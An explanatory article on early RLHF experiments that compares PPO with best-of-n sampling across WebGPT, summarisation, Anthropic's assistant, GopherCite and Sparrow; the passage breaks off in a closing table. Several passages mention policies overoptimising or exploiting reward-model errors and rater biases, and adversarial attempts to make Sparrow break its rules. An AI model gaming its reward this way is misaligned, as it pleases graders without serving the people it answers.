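# Why PPO lost to simpler methods in early RLHF experiments

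## What is PPO, and what was it compared with?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of what it writes. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns from those comparisons to score any answer, and the language model then learns to write answers that score well. Most early RLHF projects used a reinforcement learning algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) for this last step. OpenAI researchers published PPO in 2017, having tested it on simulated robots and video games.

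A far simpler procedure can do the same job as PPO. It has the model write many answers, scores them all, and keeps the best one. In some experiments between 2020 and 2022, PPO did no better than this, or did worse. The clearest case is *WebGPT*, by Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), an OpenAI system that answered questions using a web browser.

### From human comparisons to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the basic recipe into three steps: train a model that can follow requests, train a reward model on human preferences, and optimise the first model against the reward model. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used the version that WebGPT later followed. Its task was to summarise Reddit posts.

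They first fine-tuned a pretrained model to imitate summaries that people had written. The result is the supervised model, which WebGPT calls the behaviour cloning (BC) model. In reinforcement learning terms, it is a policy π, which assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible answer y to a prompt x. It computes this probability token by token, where a token is a word or part of a word.

Next came the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers choose the better of two summaries and collected 64,832 such comparisons. They took the supervised model, added a new output layer that produces a single number, and trained it to minimise

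$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where r(x, y) is the score for answer y to prompt x, y_w is the answer the labeller preferred, y_l is the other one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss is small when the preferred answer scores well above its rival.

Only the differences between these scores are meaningful, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. If one answer scores a point higher than another, the reward model predicts that people will prefer it with probability σ(1), about 73%. A two-point difference corresponds to 88%, and equal scores to 50%. The reward model only approximates human preferences, which are themselves noisy. Stiennon's labellers agreed with one another on only about 72% of the training comparisons. The model also scores only finished answers, which will matter for PPO.

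The third step is to get high-scoring answers out of the language model.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n does this without any further training. It draws n answers independently from the supervised model, scores each one, and returns the one with the highest score. WebGPT used n = 4, 16 and 64. This takes extra computation every time the system is used, since a best-of-64 system has to write 64 answers to every question and, in WebGPT's case, browse the web 64 times. PPO needs its extra computation during training. Fine-tuning the larger summarisation model (6.7 billion parameters) with PPO took Stiennon and colleagues about 320 GPU-days, after which the model needed only one sample per post.

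Doubling every score would change the results of PPO but not those of best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores.

Although best-of-n leaves the model's weights alone, it is a policy in its own right, because it makes some answers likelier and others rarer. The usual measure of how far a policy π has moved from the supervised model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: the average of log(π(y|x)/π_SFT(y|x)) over answers y that the new policy produces, where π_SFT is the supervised model and the logarithm is natural, so that the unit is the nat. For best-of-n the standard formula is

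$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula follows from ranking all the answers the supervised model might give by score. Let u be the share of the model's probability that lies at or below a given answer. For a single random answer, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1, while for the highest-scoring of n answers, u has density n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over the winning answers, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

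With n = 64, log 64 is 4.16 and 63/64 is 0.98, so the divergence is 3.2 nats. Since e^3.2 is about 24, the answers that best-of-64 returns are, on a geometric average, about 24 times as probable under best-of-64 as under the supervised model. The divergence grows slowly with n, from 0.6 nats at n = 4 to 1.8 at n = 16 and 5.2 at n = 512. Stiennon's final PPO policies had divergences of 14 and 18 nats from their supervised models. By the formula, best-of-n would need about three million samples to reach 14 nats.

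The formula is only an upper bound on the true divergence. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves this and gives a simple case where the formula is a very poor estimate. Suppose a model has only two possible answers, which are equally likely, and one is better than the other. The true divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.7 nats, however many samples best-of-n draws, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound in a different way. The formula is close to exact when the n samples are unlikely to contain the same answer twice, so it should be accurate enough for paragraph-long answers.

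The term "rejection sampling" is used for two different methods. Nakano and colleagues use it for best-of-n, while Lambert's textbook uses it for a training method and lists best-of-n separately, as a related technique. The training method, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, also draws several answers and picks the highest-scoring, but then fine-tunes the model on the selected answers. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) describes one version, RAFT, which trains the model on the best of k samples with the ordinary supervised loss. Meta also trained Llama 2 on best-of-n outputs. A model trained this way then needs only one sample per question, as a PPO model does. Comparing PPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning is therefore a comparison of two training methods, but comparing PPO with best-of-n also gives best-of-n many more attempts at each question.

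### One iteration of PPO

PPO changes the policy's weights a little at a time. It treats writing an answer as a sequence of decisions. At step t, the state s_t is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action a_t is the next token. A typical setup keeps up to four models in memory: the policy being trained, a frozen copy of the supervised model, the reward model, and a critic, which is explained in the fourth step below. One iteration runs as follows.

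1. The current policy writes answers to a batch of prompts. Its weights at this moment define π_old.
2. The reward model scores each finished answer.
3. The algorithm subtracts a KL penalty at every token, according to how far the policy's probability for that token exceeds the supervised model's.
4. The critic predicts, at every token, how much reward is still to come.
5. A formula called Generalized Advantage Estimation (GAE) combines the rewards with the critic's predictions and gives each token an advantage: how much better things went after that token than expected.
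6. The policy takes one or more gradient steps that make tokens with positive advantage likelier and tokens with negative advantage rarer, with a limit on how much any token's probability can profitably change. The critic takes its own steps towards more accurate predictions. Then the algorithm discards the batch and starts again.

The KL penalty in the third step alters the reward itself. The total reward for an answer is

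$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y|x)}$$

where β sets the strength of the penalty (0.05 in Stiennon's main runs, 0.02 in WebGPT). The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the penalty splits neatly into one piece per token. Each token's reward R_t is its piece of the penalty, and the last token's reward also includes the reward model's score. Averaged over answers, the penalty equals β times the KL divergence from the supervised model. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for it. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering, and it keeps the answers similar to the ones the reward model saw in training, where its scores are more trustworthy.

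PPO uses a critic, or value function, because the reward model scores only the finished answer. If a 40-token summary scores well, the score doesn't show which tokens were responsible. The critic, written V(s_t), estimates the expected remaining reward from any partial answer, so a token that sharply raises the estimate was probably a good one. Stiennon and colleagues made the critic a separate network of the same size as the policy and initialized it with the reward model's weights. When they had the critic and policy share a network, the policy reached lower reward.

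GAE comes from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. It starts from the one-step surprise

$$\delta_t = R_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

which compares what the critic expected before a token with the reward for that token plus what the critic expects after it. The discount factor γ shrinks later rewards; RLHF normally sets it to 1, which means no discount. After the last token the critic's value is zero by definition. The advantage of token t adds up the surprises from there to the end of the answer:

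$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the advantage estimate relies on the critic. At λ = 1 the intermediate predictions cancel, and the advantage is the reward that followed minus the critic's prediction. With γ = 1 that estimate is right on average even if the critic is poor, but it is noisy because everything that happened later in the answer affects it. At λ = 0 the critic's next prediction stands in for all later rewards, which makes the estimate much steadier but biased wherever the critic is wrong. Schulman and colleagues considered bias more dangerous than noise in principle, because more samples average noise away, but an algorithm that follows biased estimates may settle on a poor policy however much data it has.

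Stiennon et al. and Nakano et al. both set λ to 0.95, and the effect of a value below 1 compounds over a long answer. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu et al. (2026) write GAE as a weighted average in which the estimate from actual reward alone has weight λ raised to the number of steps remaining after the current one. For the first token of a 48-token summary, that weight is 0.95 to the power 47, or about 9%. The other 91% goes to estimates that use the critic's prediction at a later token. WebGPT instead treated a whole completion, such as a browser command, as one step in its GAE calculation. Its critic provided a separate baseline for each token, but the calculation did not chain these predictions from token to token.

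The last ingredient is the one that gives PPO its name, and it comes from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. The policy's gradient steps increase the average, over all tokens in the batch, of

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_t|s_t)}$$

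Here θ denotes the weights being trained, ρ_t is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer, and the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer end of that range. WebGPT used ε = 0.2. The KL penalty discourages the policy from drifting far from the supervised model over the whole of training, because that model stays fixed. Clipping restrains movement away from π_old, which is updated at every iteration, so it slows the policy's change without bounding the total.

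### A three-token answer

Suppose the policy writes a three-token answer and the reward model scores it 1.0, with β = 0.05, γ = 1 and λ = 0.95. The log-ratios and critic values below are invented, and the other values are calculated from them.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of policy probability over supervised probability | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| KL penalty term (−β times the line above) | −0.02 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
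| Reward R_t (score added at the last token) | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Critic's value V(s_t) before the token | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Surprise δ_t | 0.18 | −0.09 | 0.37 |
| Advantage with λ = 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Advantage with λ = 1 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Advantage with λ = 0 | 0.18 | −0.09 | 0.37 |

The advantages are easiest to compute backward from the last token. Token 3's advantage is its own surprise, 0.37. Token 2's is −0.09 + 0.95 × 0.37 = 0.26, and token 1's is 0.18 + 0.95 × 0.26 = 0.43.

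The critic's estimate fell from 0.70 to 0.60 after token 2, so with λ = 0 PPO would make that token less likely. With λ = 0.95, the good final score outweighs the drop, and PPO makes the token more likely. The λ = 0 update is correct if the critic is accurate, because token 2 is then the one weak token in a good answer, but if the critic is wrong, the update makes a good token less likely.

Clipping removes the gain from moving a token's probability too far in the favoured direction, but still lets the gradient correct moves in the wrong direction. Suppose the policy gave token 1 a probability of 0.30 when it wrote the answer, and the first few gradient steps have raised this to 0.39, a ratio of 1.3. The unclipped term is 1.3 × 0.43 = 0.56 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 0.43 = 0.52. The objective takes the smaller term, which stays at 0.52 if the probability rises further, so this token stops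 contributing to the gradient. If updates on other tokens had instead lowered the probability to 0.21, a ratio of 0.7, the unclipped term would be the smaller one, and the gradient would still raise the probability.

### Why PPO was the default

In the 2017 paper, Schulman and colleagues wanted an algorithm that could take several gradient steps on each batch of data, since simple policy-gradient methods take one step and discard the batch. They wrote that taking several steps naively "often leads to destructively large policy updates". In their experiments, they trained small networks on seven simulated robotics tasks and scaled the scores so that 0 was the initial random policy and 1 the best result on each task. With clipping at ε = 0.2, the average score was 0.82. Without clipping or any other restraint, it was −0.39, because training left the policy far worse than random on one task,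 a running two-legged figure called HalfCheetah.

PPO then beat the older methods on almost all of the robotics tasks. The results on 49 Atari games were more mixed. PPO won 30 games by average reward over the whole of training, which favours fast learning, but ACER, a more complicated algorithm, won 28 to PPO's 19 by performance at the end. PPO learned quickly and was robust, and its code was fairly simple. It was also familiar to the WebGPT team, because John Schulman, its first author, was one of the project's leaders. Wei and colleagues say that early RLHF pipelines relied predominantly on PPO.

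RLHF is a different setting, though. A robot controller starts from random weights and collects training data with its current policy, which one bad update can ruin. In RLHF, a language model has already been through pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and at most points in a sentence it puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that large, erratic updates are much less likely under these conditions, so there is little need for the critic and clipping that guard against them. They propose using REINFORCE, an older, simpler policy-gradient method, instead. Nobody had shown this for RLHF in 2020, and PPO was a reasonable first choice.

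### Lower scores or worse answers

"PPO lost to best-of-n" can mean two things. PPO may have been the weaker optimiser, finding answers that scored lower on the same reward model. Or it may have raised the score while people liked the answers less, because the score no longer matched the judgements it was supposed to predict. Better tuning would fix the first problem but might make the second worse.

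Even with best-of-n, people don't always prefer the answer that the reward model scores higher. Beirami and colleagues show that, for any reward function, best-of-64 can outscore a single fresh sample at most 64 times in 65, or about 98% of the time. Human judges preferred WebGPT's best-of-64 answers to single samples 68% of the time. Part of that gap comes from disagreement among people, which no reward model could remove. WebGPT's labellers agreed with each other only 73% of the time.

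On the summarisation task, a given reward score seems to have indicated about the same quality whichever method produced the summary. Stiennon and colleagues report, without giving figures, that labellers judged PPO and best-of-n summaries about equally good when their average reward was equal, even though the PPO policy was farther from the supervised model. For WebGPT, however, Nakano and colleagues found that a separately trained reward model predicted human preference well only for answers from policies that had not been trained with reinforcement learning.

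## What did WebGPT find?

WebGPT's task was harder than summarisation because the model had to find its material before writing. The questions came from ELI5, a dataset drawn from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for plain explanations. Nakano and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to research these questions on the web and write answers with references. The models had 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters.

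### Browsing, then writing

The browser was text-only. At each step the model received the question, the visible part of the current page, its quotes and actions so far, and the number of actions left. Every step began with a fresh context, so the model had no memory beyond this summary. It replied with one command, such as running a Bing search, following a link, scrolling, or quoting a passage. In one of the paper's examples, the question is how to train the neighbourhood crows to bring gifts. The model has so far run a search, clicked on a page about gifts from crows, quoted from it, and returned to the search results.

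Browsing ended when the model issued a command to stop, or when it reached a limit on the number of actions or the length of its quotes. The model then wrote its answer from the question and the quotes. To stop it from copying existing answers, the team removed Reddit and Quora from the search results and blocked any page that shared ten consecutive words with the question.

A model trained on ordinary text can't use the browser's commands, so contractors recorded about 6,000 demonstrations for it to learn from. Each took around 15 minutes and was recorded in a graphical version of the same browser. The contractors also compared about 21,500 pairs of model-written answers, spending around 10 minutes on each pair. They rated how trustworthy the references were, marked how well the references supported each claim, and then gave an overall verdict.

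Training used only the overall verdict, reduced to better, worse or equal. The team had also tried using the more detailed ratings but gained little from them, which John Schulman called a frustrating result on the podcast Talk RL.

### How the team trained with PPO

PPO and best-of-n both started from the supervised model trained on these demonstrations and optimised the reward model trained on these comparisons. PPO had to learn both browsing and writing from a single score at the end of each attempt at a question, which could include up to 100 browsing actions before the answer. Nakano and colleagues noticed that the writing stage explained slightly more of the variation in scores than the browsing stage did, although it took far fewer steps. So after each attempt, they had the policy write 15 more answers from the same quotes and trained on those too, which gave 16 scored answers per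 browsing session.

WebGPT reports that the extra answers roughly doubled sample efficiency, so PPO could make the same progress with about half as many samples. The PPO model in the comparison had therefore benefited from some work on the training method. But the extra answers gave it no more practice at browsing, and after training it still browsed only once per question.

### The results

When the 175B models wrote one answer each, people preferred the PPO model's answer to the supervised model's 58% of the time. They preferred the supervised model's best of 64 answers to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. A method that made no difference would score 50%.

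These percentages are easier to compare as log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), the same scale as the reward model's scores. PPO gained 0.32 and best-of-64 gained 0.75, about 2.3 times as much. The paper doesn't report a direct comparison of the two. If the gains can be subtracted, as the reward model's formula assumes, people would prefer best-of-64 to PPO about 61% of the time, which is σ(0.43).

PPO did improve the model, although the result is usually described as a defeat. The paper's scaling experiments give a rough idea of the size of the improvement. Doubling the supervised model's parameter count raised its score on a separate reward model by about 0.09, so PPO's gain of 0.32 is roughly what you would expect from making the model twelve times larger. The trend was noisy, and a reward model's score is only a proxy for human preference, but the gain is not trivial. Nakano and colleagues said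 that reinforcement learning helped when less computation was available for answering.

WebGPT also combined PPO with best-of-n, by drawing several answers from the PPO model and keeping the one with the highest score. It compared this with best-of-n from the supervised model, using n = 4 for the 760M model, 16 for the 13B model and 64 for the 175B model. PPO added little or no benefit at any of the three sizes. The evidence from the two smaller models is weaker, because the team spent less effort tuning them and a bug affected the reward models that PPO used at those sizes.

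A model that writes better answers on average won't necessarily have a better best answer, because best-of-n also depends on how much the answers vary. Nakano and colleagues pointed out that reinforcement learning reduces the policy's entropy, which makes its answers less varied.

An invented example shows how this could cancel PPO's gain. Suppose the supervised model's scores on a question follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The best of 64 answers will score about 2.3 points above the average. If PPO raises the average by 0.32 but reduces the standard deviation to 0.86, the best of 64 scores no higher than before. Another possible explanation in the paper is that both methods optimise the same imperfect reward model, so using one after the other may mostly exploit the same errors further.

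The team left PPO out of the final system for simplicity, since it added little to best-of-n. People preferred the final 175B best-of-64 system's answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answer 69% of the time.

### A better baseline shrank PPO's lead

PPO's lead over the supervised model was originally larger. Nakano and colleagues closed much of the gap just by tuning two settings of the supervised model. They don't say how large the gap had been.

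One setting was the number of epochs, or passes through the demonstrations. Training normally stops when the model's predictions on held-out demonstrations stop improving. The team found that the reward model's score usually kept rising after that point, so they used the score to decide when to stop and trained the 175B model for three epochs.

The other setting was the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. A temperature below 1 makes the model pick high-probability tokens more often than it would under its learned probabilities. The team chose 0.8 for its final models after human evaluations.

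Some of the improvement that PPO first seemed to add could therefore be achieved with much less compute. Temperature may be part of the explanation, because PPO also makes a policy less random. If the supervised model was sampling too randomly at first, PPO would have gained an advantage just by correcting that. This is only a guess, because the paper doesn't separate the effect of temperature from that of the number of epochs.

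The 58% figure measures what PPO added to a well-tuned supervised model. WebGPT used human evaluations and the reward model's score to choose the supervised model's settings, so that model had already benefited from some human feedback before PPO began. PPO would have looked better against a carelessly tuned supervised model.

### How reliable are the percentages?

The error bars in the paper's charts show one standard error in each direction, but the paper doesn't give their numerical sizes or the number of comparisons behind the 58% and 68% figures. With 500 comparisons for each figure, one standard error would be about 2 percentage points, and both PPO's lead over the supervised model and best-of-64's larger gain would be clear. With only 100 for each, it would be about 5 points, and chance could plausibly explain either difference. At ten minutes each, 500 comparisons take more than 80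 hours. The team called human evaluations "noisy and expensive" and used them sparingly when tuning.

The best-of-64 result has some further support. Nakano and colleagues trained a second reward model on separate comparisons and used it to predict how often people would prefer best-of-n answers. The obvious way to do this is to draw n new answers for every trial, which wastes a lot of samples. Instead they drew a larger batch of N answers to each question and ranked them from worst to best by the original reward model's score. They then averaged the second reward model's scores, giving the answer in position i the weight

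$$\binom{i-1}{n-1}\Big/\binom{N}{n}$$

This is the fraction of all possible groups of n answers in which that answer has the highest original score. With four answers and n = 2, for example, there are six possible pairs. The best answer has the highest score in three of them, the second best in two, the third in one and the worst in none.

These predictions matched human preferences well for n up to 64. This check doesn't work for policies trained with reinforcement learning, so the evidence for PPO's 58% comes only from human comparisons.

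The human judgements have limits, partly because five of the 56 contractors supplied about half of all the data. Labellers also often disagreed with one another. Random disagreement pulls percentages towards 50%, so it would make both methods' gains look smaller without favouring either. On Talk RL, Schulman was less worried about noise than about biases that many raters share, such as a liking for longer answers. A reward model can learn such a bias from the comparisons, and a policy that exploits it may please the labellers without giving better answers.

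The labellers also didn't check facts for themselves. They were instructed to judge whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported each claim, because independent research would have been difficult and subjective. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2023) compared 50 of the explanations WebGPT's labellers gave for their choices with 50 from subject experts who had compared other answers. The experts mentioned factuality 36 times, compared with 20 for the labellers, and treated completeness as decisive 12 times, compared with 6. The labellers gave more weight to conciseness and specific detail.

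The two groups judged different questions, which may explain part of the contrast, and the experts often disagreed among themselves too. Still, the 58% and 68% figures measure the preferences of careful non-specialists, and experts might have found either gain larger or smaller.

The cost of human judgements also limited what anyone could learn about the difference between the two methods. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave this expense as the reason nobody had carefully measured the harm from optimising a reward model too far. Two of the three had led the WebGPT project. Their joint 2022 study replaced human judges with another reward model.

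### Four possible reasons

Nakano and colleagues suggested four reasons why best-of-n might have beaten PPO when both used the same reward model:

- Best-of-n makes many attempts at each question, and the extra computation may help in itself.
- The web is unpredictable, and best-of-n can visit many more sites and then judge what it found with hindsight.
- The reward model learned mainly from answers by supervised and best-of-n policies, so it may have been easier for PPO to overoptimise.
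- PPO needs hyperparameter tuning and best-of-n does not.

The paper didn't test these conjectures separately. OpenAI's April 2022 blog post *Measuring Goodhart's law* is still tentative, attributing best-of-64's win "perhaps in part" to the larger number of websites it visited. It adds that even best-of-4 significantly boosted human preference, so best-of-n didn't need dozens of attempts to be useful.

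If the extra attempts or extra browsing made the difference, PPO may have trained the model well and lost only because that model answered each question once. If the cause was poor tuning or errors in the reward model, PPO training produced a worse model than it could have. One way to find out would have been to fine-tune a model using rejection sampling and compare it with the PPO model, with each giving one answer per question. The WebGPT paper doesn't include this comparison.

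## Did PPO lose in other experiments from 2020 to 2022?

At least four other RLHF projects from these years compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n. Two used PPO, and neither team reported that it lost to best-of-n. The other two, both at DeepMind, used a simpler algorithm than PPO. In both, best-of-n did better than a reinforcement-learning model that had fewer attempts at each question.

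### The two PPO projects

Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n mainly to check whether people's ratings kept rising as a score rose, sampling up to 2,048 summaries per post. They could raise the average reward by increasing n for best-of-n or by lowering the penalty weight β for PPO. They report, in only a few sentences of an appendix, that the two methods' summaries were about equally good at the same average reward.

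The paper gives no data for this claim, but its list of the comparisons used to train the final reward model offers a clue. In five batches, labellers compared a best-of-n policy directly with a PPO policy. In two of these, the policies had optimised different reward models. In the other three, listed below, all the policies started from the same 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model and optimised the same earlier reward model.

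| Best-of-n policy | KL divergence (nats) | PPO policy | KL divergence (nats) | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 8 | 1.2 | β = 0.10 | 3.8 | 752 |
| n = 64 | 3.2 | β = 0.07 | 9.4 | 218 |
| n = 512 | 5.2 | β = 0.05 | 19.0 | 216 |

The paper doesn't report the outcomes or whether the claim of equal quality is based on these pairs. If it is, the team could have missed a modest difference. With 218 comparisons, the standard error is about 3.4 percentage points, so a true 55–45 split could easily look like a tie.

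PPO's KL divergence from the supervised model was three to four times that of the best-of-n policy in the same row. Its summaries weren't necessarily worse, because KL divergence counts every change in the probabilities, including changes that don't affect quality. For example, a policy that settles on one of several equally good wordings diverges from the supervised model, but a reader of a single summary wouldn't notice.

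Matching the policies on reward also doesn't show which method reaches a high reward more easily. But the result does count against the idea that PPO generally earns high rewards without producing better outputs, at least over the range of rewards that both methods reached.

PPO also made a large difference on this task. People preferred the 1.3B PPO model's summaries to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. On the log-odds scale that is a difference of 0.73, more than twice PPO's gain in WebGPT. The two gains aren't strictly comparable, because here each model was compared with human summaries, while in WebGPT the models were compared with each other. Part of the gain came from the PPO models writing longer summaries, which explained about a third of the gap between PPO and supervised learning for the 6.7B models.

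The second PPO project was a chat assistant from Anthropic, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers chatted with two 52B models at once and chose the better reply at each turn. The team converted these choices into Elo scores, the rating scale used in chess. Best-of-n improved steadily over single replies as n rose from 4 to 16 to 64, and the final PPO models seemed to do about as well as best-of-64 or better.

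Bai and colleagues made this comparison only "very roughly and heuristically", because the best-of-n models came from an earlier stage of the project that used different data and settings. The team later collected more comparisons and trained the final PPO policy's reward model on all of them. Best-of-64 might also have improved with that reward model.

The way the team collected these comparisons may also have helped PPO. Roughly once a week for about five weeks, they gave crowdworkers their latest PPO models, retrained the reward model on the new comparisons, and trained new PPO models against it. The reward model was therefore repeatedly trained on the kind of answers PPO produced. WebGPT's reward model had been trained mainly on supervised and best-of-n answers, which Nakano and colleagues suggested as one reason PPO lost.

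Bai's team tested the value of the newer data by running PPO twice with identical settings and equal numbers of comparisons. The first run's reward model was trained only on answers from the starting model, and the second's on an even mixture of answers from the starting model, best-of-n and earlier PPO models. Crowdworkers preferred the policy from the second run. Because the mixture added best-of-n and PPO answers together, we can't tell from this experiment how much the PPO answers contributed.

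Anthropic also started from a different kind of model. It had not fine-tuned the model on human demonstrations, as OpenAI had for WebGPT, but had only trained it to behave as if it had just read a prompt containing examples of a helpful assistant. In WebGPT, PPO's lead shrank when the supervised model was better tuned, so PPO may have had more room to improve Anthropic's model. Best-of-n started from the same model but could only choose among replies that the model already gave reasonably often.

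The paper makes a small error in estimating how far best-of-64 moves from the starting model. It gives the KL divergence as log 64, or 4.2 nats, but the standard formula gives 3.2. The larger figure would be right for a policy that always answered from the top 1/64 of the starting model's distribution. With best-of-64, all 64 samples fall outside that group about 37% of the time.

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), best-of-n models were the hardest to provoke into harmful output, although larger RLHF models were more resistant than smaller ones.

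### A similar loss without PPO

The result closest to WebGPT's came from GopherCite, a 280B DeepMind model that answered questions and supported each answer with a quotation from a web page. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues trained it with advantage actor-critic (A2C) rather than PPO in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022). Like PPO, A2C uses a critic to estimate advantages, but it takes only one gradient step on each batch and doesn't use PPO's clipping. The team added a KL penalty, as the PPO projects did.

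Human raters judged whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it, and the team took the majority vote. One set of test questions came from NaturalQuestions, whose factual questions often need only a name or a date, and the other came from ELI5, WebGPT's main source of questions. The table shows how often answers were judged both plausible and supported.

| | NaturalQuestions (115 questions) | ELI5 (121 questions) |
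|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, one answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| A2C model, one answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Supervised model, best-of-64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| A2C model with best-of-n | 74.8% (n = 64) | 66.9% (n = 16) |

A2C improved single answers by about 10 percentage points on each dataset, while best-of-64 improved them by 30 points on NaturalQuestions and 22 on ELI5. As in WebGPT, reinforcement learning helped, but best-of-64 helped more. Best-of-64's lead over a single A2C answer is well beyond chance on NaturalQuestions but less certain on ELI5, where it is slightly under two standard errors.

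This makes it harder to blame WebGPT's result on clipping or repeated gradient steps on the same data, the features that distinguish PPO from A2C. GopherCite used neither, and single answers from its reinforcement-learning model still fell well behind best-of-64. Either feature might still have caused trouble in WebGPT. GopherCite doesn't show whether the same pattern would occur without a critic, because A2C has one too.

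DeepMind's next system, Sparrow, was a 70B chat assistant that could search the web. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, again used A2C, which they described as equivalent to REINFORCE with a baseline. They also tried V-MPO, a more complex algorithm, and found that it used more computation without significantly improving performance. This is consistent with the idea that the choice of algorithm wasn't what limited reinforcement learning, but the evidence is weak because they give no figures.

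In Sparrow, best-of-n also determined whether a reply cited evidence, because the system wrote half of its candidate replies using a web search and half without. Even in its basic form, the A2C model wrote two replies and kept the better one. When it cited evidence for a factual reply, raters found the reply plausible and the evidence sufficient 68% of the time. The supervised model reached 76% with best-of-8. A supervised model that wrote only one reply and chose whether to search reached 57%.

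The 8-point gap between the A2C model and supervised best-of-8 is a little over two standard errors. It covers only replies that came with evidence, so it doesn't measure how well each model handled the rest of a conversation.

In both DeepMind systems, best-of-n had more sources as well as more attempts. GopherCite retrieved up to ten search results and cycled through them, showing the model one page per sample, so best-of-64 chose from several answers for each page. Sparrow's best-of-8 used two search queries and four results. Nakano and colleagues had suggested that best-of-n benefited from visiting more websites, and neither DeepMind comparison separates that benefit from that of writing more answers.

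### Adding best-of-n to a model trained by reinforcement learning

The comparison is fairer when both models get the same number of attempts. In WebGPT, best-of-n from the PPO model was little or no better than best-of-n from the supervised model. Menick and colleagues similarly conclude that supervised fine-tuning beats reinforcement learning once both use best-of-n, though their results are more mixed than that.

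On NaturalQuestions, the supervised model passed on 92 of the 115 questions with best-of-64, and the A2C model passed on 86. On ELI5, the A2C model passed on 81 of the 121 questions, and the supervised model passed on 70. The A2C model used best-of-16 on ELI5 because that value of n had worked best, but the paper reports that it was ahead there for every number of samples tested. Chance could plausibly explain either gap.

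When raters compared the systems' answers with human-written ones, A2C's advantage on ELI5 nearly disappeared. With best-of-64 for both models, raters preferred the A2C model's answers over the human-written ones 42.9% of the time and the supervised model's 41.7% of the time. On NaturalQuestions, the rates were 44.1% for A2C and 49.5% for the supervised model.

Menick's team offered two explanations for A2C's weaker result on NaturalQuestions but tested neither. One is that A2C made the model's answers less varied, as PPO may have done in WebGPT. The other is that A2C trained on four ELI5 questions for every one from NaturalQuestions, so it may have specialised in longer explanations. The training mixture more easily explains the difference between the two datasets. A loss of variety should have hurt results on both, although a larger improvement in the average ELI5 answer could have hidden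 the damage there.

On ELI5, raters found the chosen answers plausible less often when best-of-n chose from more of the A2C model's answers. The reward model was evidently giving some poor answers high scores, and a larger n made best-of-n more likely to choose one of them.

Sparrow's results were more favourable to RL. Raters found 78% of the evidence-backed replies acceptable when the A2C model used best-of-8, against 76% for the supervised model with best-of-8. That gap is too small to mean much, but the A2C model with best-of-8 did best of all Sparrow's versions on the two main tests. These measured how often people preferred its replies to those of two baselines, and how often people could trick it into breaking a rule, such as the rule against giving financial advice.

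Glaese and colleagues called the two methods complementary. Best-of-n raised people's preference for every type of model tested, and reinforcement learning reduced rule-breaking compared with a model guided only by a prompt. The reinforcement learning training included hostile questions, some from people and some from another language model, so the policy had been trained on conversations like those in the rule-breaking test.

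The two methods also weren't optimising quite the same score. Sparrow had one reward model for people's preferences and another for rule-following. For best-of-n, the team multiplied a preference score by an average of the rule scores. For A2C, they put the two scores on a common scale and added them, then added rewards for brevity and correct formatting. This may have made the two methods less likely to exploit the same errors than they were in WebGPT, but the team didn't run a comparison in which both methods used the same score.

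### How general was the result?

| Study | Task | Algorithm | n | Judges | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakano and colleagues (WebGPT) | Answering questions by browsing the web | PPO | 64 | Contractors | PPO gained less than best-of-n and added little to it |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Summarising Reddit posts | PPO | 8 to 512 in the listed direct comparisons | Hired labellers | About equal at equal reward; no data given |
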